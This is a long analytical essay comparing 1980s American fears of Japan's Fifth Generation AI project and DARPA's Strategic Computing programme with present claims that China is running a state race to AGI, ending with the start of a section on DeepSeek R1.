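The best-known warning was *The fifth generation* (1983), by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that Japan was about to take over artificial intelligence, a field that Americans had invented. Present fears about Chinese AI resemble this argument. Lehmann-Haupt (1983) reviewed the book for the New York Times and described it as pointing "with a trembling finger" at Japan's commitment.

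Feigenbaum was a leading developer of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. He knew the technology as well as anyone, but he also stood to gain from American spending on it. DARPA had long funded his research, and he recommended the agency to Congress as one possible answer to Japan. He had also helped found Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two expert-system companies that later received Strategic Computing contracts. These ties don't show that he was insincere. The Air Force generals who forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles similarly combined expertise with self-interest.

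Recent history made his warning plausible. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in consumer electronics and, within about a decade, in memory chips. A senior congressional aide, Anthony Battista, told DARPA's director in April 1983 that there was "every indication" the same would happen in computers. But Japanese companies had won those markets by manufacturing known products better, whereas nobody yet knew how to make a machine that reasoned like a person.

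John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, raised a related doubt when he reviewed the book for Reason magazine. Haddad (1984), in *fifth generation*, circulated the review on an early online discussion group. McCarthy thought the project's term for what its computers would do, "knowledge information processing", was vague and promised advances towards AI without committing to any particular performance. If so, an outsider could hardly forecast when Japan would succeed, or say afterwards exactly how far it had fallen short.

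### What DARPA's leaders believed

Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, had wanted more money before Japan announced its Fifth Generation project. He took the job in 1979 on the understanding that the budget would grow, and by 1982 it had reached $82 million. Roland and Shiman write that he conceived Strategic Computing as a source of patronage for his "professional family", the researchers his office supported. His technical argument was that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that advances in one would help the others.

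In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn gave competition with Japan as the main reason for the programme. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field" and warned that Japan planned to outspend the United States five to one on some of the technology. By his draft of May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the foreign danger. The executive summary of DARPA's October 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, concentrates on military uses and doesn't mention Japan.

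DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, went to Japan with Kahn to look at the Fifth Generation project, and they concluded that Japan was far behind the United States and heading down the wrong technical path. Cooper still continued to talk about Japan when he met members of Congress. He later recalled that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", and that he had made the trip specifically to gather material for that argument. Congress approved the Strategic Computing Initiative, and on 8 December 1983 President Reagan signed the budget that funded it.

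The people who proposed Strategic Computing already held the lower estimate of the Japanese threat when Congress approved the money. They had no reason to correct the higher one, because it helped them win support for a programme they wanted anyway. Cooper gave this account years later and may have exaggerated his own shrewdness. His boss at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, seems to have been genuinely worried about Japan, as were some university researchers. A modest research programme could also have been a sensible hedge against a country that had just captured the market for memory chips.

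Kahn and Cooper also doubted the Japanese approach to machine intelligence, but they did not doubt that the goal was within reach. Roland and Shiman quote an estimate that the human brain performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, while computers of the late 1970s performed about 2 × 10<sup>7</sup>. Kahn's most ambitious target was for signal-processing machines to reach a trillion operations a second by 1990, a millionth of the brain's estimated speed. A machine could be useful without matching the whole brain, but two members of a Pentagon advisory panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, warned in 1984 that AI was less ready than DARPA's plan suggested.

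### Responses outside the Pentagon

Early in 1982 William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, brought together eighteen industry leaders in Florida. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which carried out long-term research for its member companies. Nineteen companies had joined by the time it opened in September 1983, and it invested about $300 million over the next eight years. Congress reduced the risk that such cooperation would break competition law. Unlike MITI's project, MCC depended on companies that were free to leave, and many left when the results disappointed them.

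Britain sent a delegation of academics, officials and business people to Japan in October 1981. Its Alvey programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990, spent about £350 million on joint research by companies and universities, roughly £200 million of it from the government. The European Community's ESPRIT programme also began in 1984, with a first phase worth about 1.5 billion ECU, the Community's accounting currency, half of it from industry. ESPRIT was only partly a response to the Fifth Generation, because European officials and electronics companies had discussed joint research before the Japanese project started and were also worried about American competition.

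Neither Alvey nor ESPRIT depended on Japan building a reasoning machine, since both covered many kinds of computing. Alvey didn't save Britain's largest computer company, ICL, from Japanese competition. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies in the Fifth Generation project, bought 80 percent of ICL. Fujitsu owed its strength to conventional computers, so people who feared Japanese industry were partly right even though the machine that had alarmed them didn't work as advertised.

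### What the Japanese project achieved

Engineers on the Fifth Generation project built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors. By the project's own measurements, the machines performed more than 100 million inferences a second, the lower end of the speed target. Researchers also wrote an operating system and experimental programs for law, genetics and chip design. The work made an important contribution to concurrent logic programming, the family of languages that includes KL1.

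The Fifth Generation machines didn't hold everyday conversations or reason broadly, and almost no companies bought them. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that standard workstations could compete with the project's specialised hardware. Faster inference also didn't give the machines the knowledge to reason from. People still had to write the rules by hand, and nobody had found a way to write down enough of what an ordinary person knows.

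People recognized the Fifth Generation project's failure at different times. Kahn and Cooper had discounted the project by 1983. Doubts spread among computer scientists in the later 1980s, as the project produced research machines but showed no sign of yielding a dominant product. The general verdict came in June 1992, when the project presented its results at a conference in Tokyo and the foreign press called it a failure. MITI released the software for free, which suggests that it no longer expected the software to earn much money.

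### A robot vehicle in Colorado

Strategic Computing was meant to show its results in weapons. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, DARPA chose projects to appeal to the military services: a "pilot's associate" to advise Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy, and robotic vehicles for the Army. Cooper thought difficult military tasks would drive the research forward, while Kahn preferred to fund the research and see what uses came of it.

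The robotic vehicle attracted the most attention. DARPA's plan described a scout that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 km/h, choosing its own route and avoiding obstacles. To plan its route, it would need an expert system that applied 7,000 rules a second, while existing systems applied 50 to 100.

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the vehicle, an eight-wheeled box almost three metres wide with a camera on top. At its first demonstration, near Denver in May 1985, it followed 1,016 metres of paved road in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h. It steered by sight for 870 metres and covered the rest using stored data or estimating its position. DARPA said this was a hundred times faster than any previous autonomous vehicle.

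The engineers then found that changes in light could make the vision software fail. The vehicle lost the edge of the road in shadow, and in autumn the low sun reflecting off pebbles in the tarmac caused errors. A program that worked on flat ground failed on hills, and its replacement failed on curves. In the summer of 1987 the vehicle drove across open ground, around bushes and gullies, along a route it had planned itself. By November it could reach 20 km/h on a road and steer around plastic rubbish bins.

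This was progress, but the demonstrations hindered the research they were supposed to encourage. Some university and company laboratories didn't receive their contracts for vision research until August 1985 or later, after the first public run. Martin Marietta therefore used equipment it could buy immediately and wrote software to pass the next test. A panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project the day after the successful run in November 1987. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told them the project was "too much demo-driven".

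DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and keeping the vehicle as a test bed would have cost another $3–4 million a year. The Army had shown little interest. One officer complained that such a large, slow, white vehicle would make an easy target, though it was only an experiment.

Some other parts of the programme went better. The Navy's Pacific Fleet helped to design its battle management software and used the trial version as a working system, which Roland and Shiman consider the most successful of the original military applications. Speech recognition met its numerical goals, partly because it ran on faster computers. But the generic expert systems, which DARPA had hoped to adapt to many tasks, produced little that the military projects could use.

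### Why DARPA cut AI

In November 1987 the mathematician Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He doubted that AI was ready for heavy investment and cut its funding sharply. The table shows how the cuts relate to what officials knew about Japan, to the programme's results, and to changes in leadership and the budget.

| Date | Japan | Strategic Computing | Leadership and budget |
|---|---|---|---|
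| 1982–1983 | Kahn and Cooper judge Japan to be far behind | DARPA proposes the programme and Congress approves it | Defence spending is rising |
| 1985 | Project continues | First vehicle demonstration | Cooper and Kahn leave; Congress passes a law to reduce the deficit |
| 1986 | Project continues | DARPA cancels plans for a second research vehicle at Carnegie Mellon | Severe budget squeeze |
| November 1987 | Project continues | Panel criticises the vehicle project | Schwartz takes over |
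| April 1988 | Project continues | DARPA cancels the vehicle | Clinton Kelly, its main supporter at DARPA, leaves |
| June 1992 | Project presents its results, short of its main aims | Computing power has replaced machine intelligence as the goal | Defence spending is falling |

The corrected view of Japan explains very little about the AI cuts. DARPA's leaders had reached that view at least four years before the cuts, and most of the public didn't hear it until about four years afterward. Growing doubt about Japan in the late 1980s may have made the cuts easier to defend in Congress, but nothing in Roland and Shiman's account of the Autonomous Land Vehicle's cancellation suggests that Japan was a factor.

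The budget squeeze came first and wasn't aimed at AI. DARPA had planned to spend $50 million, $95 million and $150 million in the programme's first three fiscal years. Continuing at $150 million a year through 1993 would have brought the total to about $1.35 billion. The programme actually spent roughly $1 billion, about a quarter less. A shortfall of that size would force any manager to drop projects, but it doesn't explain why AI suffered more than parallel computers.

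The programme's results and the change of leadership together explain that choice better than either does alone. The vehicle and the expert systems had given a sceptic good reasons to cut AI, while parallel computers were making progress that was easy to measure. But Kahn, who had conceived the programme, would probably have treated the same disappointments as a reason to give the research more time. By the end of 1985, only a handful of the people who had planned Strategic Computing in 1983 still worked at DARPA, so few insiders were left to argue for more time.

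DARPA then concentrated on what it called high-performance computing, which meant building faster machines, many of them parallel. Its stated goal changed from machine intelligence to "grand challenges", such as large problems in science. Roland and Shiman write that the strategy and even the tactics stayed the same. The new rationale had some merit of its own, because scientists wanted faster computers whether or not the machines could think. The continued spending is hard to attribute to momentum, especially since DARPA cut the part that had performed worst.

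### What the money left behind

DARPA's support helped a start-up called Thinking Machines build the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 very simple processors. Its designer, Danny Hillis, had intended it for AI, but many buyers used it for scientific calculations. The company sold at least 70 before it went bankrupt in 1994. MCC's Cyc project, begun in 1984, had people enter common-sense knowledge by hand. It later became a separate company.

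Reviewers of Roland and Shiman's book have judged the programme differently. *ARPA and SCI* calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, contrasts the huge sums spent on AI with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed with almost no financial support. The comparison is a little unfair, since the web ran on networks that DARPA and others had funded for years. Roland and Shiman make the stronger point that the planners missed the significance of the personal computer, which was already on sale when Kahn took office. Competition in that market eventually paid for far more research than the $1 billion DARPA spent.

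Research on robot vehicles also continued after the programme ended. Carnegie Mellon had built its own research van, partly because Martin Marietta's vehicle was always busy preparing for demonstrations, and the university kept working after the cancellation. By 1995 it had built five vehicles, one of which had driven at 62 miles per hour on a highway. That vehicle used an approach Strategic Computing had discounted, neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that people have written.

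## The claim that China is running a state race to AGI

Since 2017 American officials, politicians and technology executives have often claimed that China's government is racing to build AGI before the United States does. The warnings about Japan's Fifth Generation project were similar, but Japan had announced its project and its targets. China has announced that it aims to lead the world in AI, but it has not announced a programme to reach AGI first, so the dispute is mostly about what the Chinese government intends.

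People who claim that China is running a state race to AGI usually add that the first country with AGI would gain lasting dominance. This second claim is about the technology, and its truth doesn't depend on whether China is racing.

### From a Chinese plan to an American one

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published an AI development plan that aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles took notice immediately, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In a sponsored magazine article, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as important as the space race.

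The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. The story comes from a New Yorker profile, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, which its writers discuss in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. One official concluded that the claim was a "sales pitch", though Altman may have believed it. If the profile is accurate, some officials discounted the most specific version of the claim long before their doubts became public in 2026.

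In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted Chinese access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

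These warnings were mostly about AI in general. AGI became central after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when three ideas spread among American policymakers: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive advantage. Together, these ideas made the competition look like a race that would end when someone built AGI, although none of them is about China.

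Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a widely read 2024 essay that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a U.S. "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Altman had reportedly used the same comparison to describe what China was already doing.

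The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the idea of a race but made AGI less important to it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy at the time, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". On this view, the United States wins by selling its chips and software widely, and the administration has loosened some of its predecessor's limits on chip exports.

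Officials who doubted that AGI was near still described a race with China, but their rationale and their idea of how to win it had changed. Krishnan objected to the forecast of the technology, and the officials did not change their rationale because of anything new they had learned about China.

### AGI in China's published plans

China's most detailed national plan for AI, called AI Plus, came out in August 2025 and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to get factories, offices and public services to use AI, partly to raise productivity as the population ages. Its targets for AI agents and smart devices are 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, which adds that nobody has made clear what the percentages measure.

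China's five-year plan of March 2026 includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (AGI), but the wording doesn't commit the government to any particular method, date or budget. The Chinese term also translates as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so it sounds less momentous than the English one. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

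Public documents are weak evidence about secret programmes, since the United States didn't announce the Manhattan Project either. A better test is whether the Chinese government has gathered the resources such a programme would need. Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to centralise compute, a step it considers necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI as American companies understand it. CIA analysts reasoned similarly in 1960 that building a large Soviet missile force should have left traces.

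The absence of visible centralised compute is stronger evidence against a secret Chinese state programme to build AGI if outsiders would probably notice such a programme. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent chance that the programme exists. She thinks outsiders would have a 70 percent chance of noticing it, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it didn't exist. Seeing no sign of one should then lower her estimate to about 7 percent. If outsiders would notice a real programme only 30 percent of the time, her estimate should fall only to about 16 percent. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show who controls the chips or what they are being used to train, so she has some reason to prefer the 30 percent assumption.

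Some Chinese scientists also doubt the American method. Zhu Songchun leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Both argue that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. A government that believed them might pursue AGI through robotics and would have less need to concentrate chips. That would still be a kind of race, but a different one from the one American officials describe.

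It's also hard to separate what China wants to do from what it has the resources to do. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scaling up compute. She may well be right, but then the restraint could end if chips became plentiful. American export controls, which grew out of fear of a race, might be one reason that China isn't racing. If so, the evidence against a race partly reflects the effect of those controls.

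### The evidence for concern

The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and concluded that it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. China had published much the same goal, with the same date, nine years earlier. The assessment supports the view that China wants to lead in AI, but neither of the conclusions reported here mentions AGI.

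Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, do say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised around $2 billion from its investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison slightly overstates the American advantage, because Alibaba can fund its research from its other businesses. A determined state could make up the shortfall, but there is little sign that the Chinese government has tried to.

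The government's power over these companies gives more cause for concern. Carlos Perez, a security specialist at TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that Alibaba and Tencent work under close official oversight and have legal obligations tied to state investment. Beijing could therefore probably redirect private laboratories faster than Washington. That is a good reason to keep watching for a decision to race to AGI, but it isn't evidence that Beijing has made one.

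Perez also points out that China has models it hasn't released, so outsiders can't judge their capabilities. He concludes that the gap with the United States may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. American companies also have unreleased models, but people who cite China's as a reason for alarm usually mention only the possibility that the gap is smaller.

The evidence for a state race is strongest in military AI. Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian report in *US, China race to build AI weapons* that in September 2025 China paraded drones designed to fly beside fighter jets, and that Pentagon officials concluded the American programme for such aircraft was behind. American officials also say that China is developing systems in which dozens of drones coordinate an attack without human input. DeepSeek has joined the Chinese military's effort to modernise its health care, and the Pentagon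 put Alibaba and Baidu on its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026.

None of these uses requires AGI. Aaron Estes, a former American intelligence official, argues that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster. If he is right, China has a good military reason to do what AI Plus describes and no special reason to reach AGI first.

Chinese companies also release the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can download and run them. In August 2026 Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because it worried about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, then published them anyway. A government that saw these models as the path to a decisive advantage would probably have stopped the release. Rendall and colleagues also note that they don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms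 race. China could be releasing ordinary models while hiding better ones, but anyone claiming this would need separate evidence.

### What officials can and can't rule out

Satellite photographs corrected the missile gap estimates in a way that nearly everyone had to accept. There has been no such correction for the claim that China is running a state race to AGI. The table separates the statements that people combine when they talk about this race.

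| Statement | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017 | Intelligence agencies reportedly found none | Corrected, if the New Yorker's account is right |
| China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Its own plan of 2017 and the US assessment of 2026 | Not in dispute |
| China's public strategy gives priority to AGI | AI Plus omits it; the five-year plan mentions it cautiously | Contradicted by the main documents |
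| Chinese companies want to build AGI | Several chief executives say so | True, with much less money than American rivals |
| China is secretly running a state programme to reach AGI first | No public sign of centralised compute | Unproven, and hard to rule out |
| China will start such a programme if AGI looks close | The state has the power to redirect companies | Open |

A careful official could accept everything in the table and still worry about the last row. That worry justifies watching for signs of a change and being ready to respond, much as McNamara's spare production capacity would have covered a sudden Soviet buildup. The worry is a weaker reason for policies that assume the race has already begun.

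### Who uses the claim, and for what

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. The Transformer article summarises the paper and shares an author with it, so the two count as one source. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of the organisations the article credits with shaping Biden's policy.

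Companies have used the claim against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

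Warning that the United States will lose to China doesn't always get a policy enacted. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI gave this warning, and the House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether dropping safety rules would help to win it. He thinks it would help only if a lead lasts, if the rules really slow companies down, and if the extra speed does more for national security than the rules would have done. On whether a lead lasts, he cites a measure by which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Giving up lasting protections makes less sense if the lead is short-lived. But an official could also see a narrow gap as a reason to hurry, as Sacks did when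 he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*).

Defence companies have used the race to argue for contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Bloomberg Government counted $5 billion for 2020, evidently using a broader measure. The timing doesn't show that any particular contract was awarded because of fear of China, since the armed forces had other reasons to buy software.

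The claim also helps to justify building data centres. In its advice to the government on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave competition with China as a reason for its requests, including faster construction of data centres. Aschenbrenner's essay called for a trillion-dollar buildout of computing and energy. He then started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now reportedly worth over $1.5 billion. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Doug Kelly, who runs a Meta-funded lobbying group, has blamed Chinese propaganda for a campaign against data centres.

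AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the arms-race framing as a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage. That seems to describe the companies' interests correctly, but a claim isn't false just because it serves someone's interests. The Army and Navy had selfish reasons to forecast few Soviet missiles in 1960, and their forecasts were the most accurate.

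Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that beating China requires tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia, which designs the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each position suits the company that holds it, since controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and exports bring Nvidia customers. Both companies argue from the need to beat China, so that premise can't do much to settle whether to sell China chips.

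### Comparisons with the missile gap

In October 2026 two articles compared the fear of Chinese AI with the missile gap and drew different lessons from the comparison. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) thinks that people who say slowing American AI development would let China win misread China's capabilities. On this reading, the present fear resembles the missile estimates of 1957 because both overstate a rival's strength.

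The other article, in Foreign Policy, argues that Washington may be making a worse mistake than in the 1950s because it is measuring the wrong thing, according to Minval Politika's summary. Americans compare the performance of the most advanced models, while Beijing tracks how widely people and factories use AI. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in the latest year reported, more than the rest of the world combined, and seven of the nine most popular models on one large platform in mid-September 2026 were Chinese. Nobody can recall open-weight models once people have downloaded them, so American proposals for an emergency off switch wouldn't work on them.

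The two lessons would have different effects on spending. If American officials agreed with Vagle, they would have less reason to hurry. If they agreed with Foreign Policy, they might replace the race to AGI with a race to spread American AI through factories and foreign markets, which is close to what Sacks already wanted. A correction about AGI could then leave the total effort as large as before.

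The comparison with the missile gap is seriously limited because an intention to build AGI is harder to observe than a missile force. By September 1961 analysts could count Soviet launch sites, and a rival with few launchers could not hide a large force for long. An intention to build AGI could form within months, and the most important evidence of it would be in private conversations among a few leaders. Older American estimates of Soviet plans for war may be a closer parallel, since analysts kept postponing the predicted date of war without being able to refute the plans.

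### How large a lead would be enough

In the Cold War, analysts who overestimated the Soviet Union thought they were risking only "over insurance". That reasoning is weaker for AGI. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time for research on keeping advanced AI under human control and would push competitors to loosen their safety rules. If they are right, exaggerating the threat is no longer the cautious choice, because believing in a race that doesn't exist can add to the danger.

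Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he said that the size of the American lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, limits how far democracies can slow down. If they slow by more than the lead, he wrote, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

To see what this condition allows, suppose that American laboratories are six months ahead and Chinese ones continue at their present speed. If the American laboratories stopped completely, they would lose their lead in six months. If they worked at half speed, they would lose half a month of it every month, so it would last a year.

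How fast China progresses may also depend on how fast the United States does. 80,000 Hours argues that China keeps up only with American help, especially American chips. If halving the speed of American progress cut Chinese progress to three-quarters of its present speed, the American lead would shrink by a quarter of a month each month and last two years. So the more Chinese progress depends on American progress, the more room Amodei's condition leaves for an American slowdown.

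Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down. None had a clear answer. Several said the United States should first extend its lead through stricter export controls and measures against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Amodei also wants the lead to be "as large as possible", to give democracies room to slow down. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any limit on speed.

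This objection damages Amodei's position less than that of the people Qian met. Amodei's condition requires no minimum lead before a slowdown begins, since a lead of any size permits a slowdown of the same length. But it lets the lead fall to zero, which few officials would accept. An official who wanted to keep four months of a six-month lead in reserve could slow down for only two. If the reserve must always be as large as possible, no lead is long enough to permit a slowdown. The policy has to specify how large the reserve should be, and Qian is right that nobody has proposed a figure.

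Qian thinks the number is missing because people aren't really arguing about model performance. Evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet people still say that China is catching up. They point to its talent, electricity, data, and commercial success, and to the popularity of its open-weight models and the widespread use of its AI. Qian argues that these claims often mistake plans for achievements, or resources for useful capabilities.

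China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, though people cite well-known researchers who have returned to China. Only about 1.1 percent of text on the web is in Chinese, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share the data they hold.

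Qian's replies concern the period of a possible slowdown, and they are more convincing over one or two years than over ten. If China learned to make enough good chips by then, its cheap power could matter a great deal. Someone who fears China's position in 2035 can agree with Qian about the next two years and still oppose slowing down, but they would need to explain why a few months' delay now would decide the outcome so much later.

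Aschenbrenner similarly argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed a government that cared enough about safety to use the lead that way, and they see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. The same doubt applies to Amodei's condition, because a lead makes a slowdown possible but doesn't give anyone a reason to slow down.

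### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments could reduce the problem by slowing down together, or at least by telling each other more. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. No official talks had followed as of late November 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026).

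In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) describes an American debate stuck between people who want full treaties and people who think dialogue is useless until China is desperate. He argues that the countries can cooperate without trust or consensus, because a model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou. Such cooperation doesn't require settling whether China is racing to AGI.

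Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was one of the subjects of Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026. Axios reported that month that the governments had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and to further talks, with the next exchange due by November. The Americans called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Common Dreams judged that the summit had achieved little of substance. That is somewhat harsh, since a channel for reporting incidents could be useful in a crisis, but neither government announced any limit on what it would build.

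The difference in names fits the difference in published plans. American officials chose a term for AI far beyond human ability, while China's foreign-policy officials referred only to AI in general. The difference in names may only reflect diplomatic habit, and a title is weak evidence of intentions.

### How the claim could make itself true

Even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if it believes that the United States is. This would be a form of security dilemma, in which a state's weapons usually alarm its rival. Here, talk about the rival's intentions could be enough, because each side has so little other evidence.

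Some of this seems to be happening inside China's policy debate. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the White House released its Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety measures. Paul Triolo likewise argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that aggressive American policy risks conflict and undermines work on a global safety framework.

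Chinese military researchers also make threat estimates about the United States. The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found fears that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could cut the time for an American decision on nuclear use from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The newspaper suggested that such fears may make Beijing less willing to limit its arsenal of about 620 warheads. La Nouvelle Tribune cautions that the studies aren't official statements and don't show that AI can already locate hidden or mobile missiles. Similar cautions could apply to American analysts' fears of Chinese AGI.

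Competition of this kind is already visible in drones, a part of AI in which each side has real weapons to react to. After the Chinese parade of September 2025, American officials pressed defence companies to move faster, and the start-up Anduril's Ohio factory began making a similar aircraft three months ahead of schedule. Frenkel and colleagues report that operatives from China, the United States and Russia watch one another's factories and parades to work out what the others are doing.

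Whether talk alone could start a race to AGI depends on what each country thinks it would gain. Suppose each country values the outcomes at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone and takes the safety risks, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. Holding back is then the better choice if a country thinks the chance that its rival is racing is below 50 percent. If American speeches claiming that China is racing raised China's estimate of the chance that the United States is racing from 30 to 60 percent, China would start to race, which would make the claim true.

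Suppose instead that being the only side to race brings permanent dominance, worth 10 rather than 3. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, and changing the speeches wouldn't help. The belief in a decisive advantage therefore matters more than the belief about China's present intentions. If Chinese leaders came to share the American view of AGI, they would have a reason to race even if they trusted everything Washington told them. Only evidence about the technology, or an agreement both sides could verify, would remove that reason.

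So far, China's published plans show little sign that its leaders have come to share that view. AI Plus, published the month after the Action Plan, does not mention AGI. Officials must have drafted most of it before the Action Plan came out, so the five-year plan of March 2026 is a better test. That plan promises to explore paths to AGI, which is well short of a crash programme.

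## DeepSeek, Huawei and estimates of Chinese AI capability

There is better evidence of what China can build than of what it intends. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, and engineers can take a chip apart to see who made it. Even so, estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI have varied widely since January 2025, when DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released its R1 model. There is also disagreement over whether Huawei can replace the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies want, and American officials have had to decide which of those chips the companies may buy.

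### The six-million-dollar model

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rates it about equal to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek reported scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on 6 of them. DeepSeek charged about $2.20 per million output tokens (words or parts of words) for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Most of that difference was probably OpenAI's profit margin, so the price is weak evidence of what R1 cost to build.

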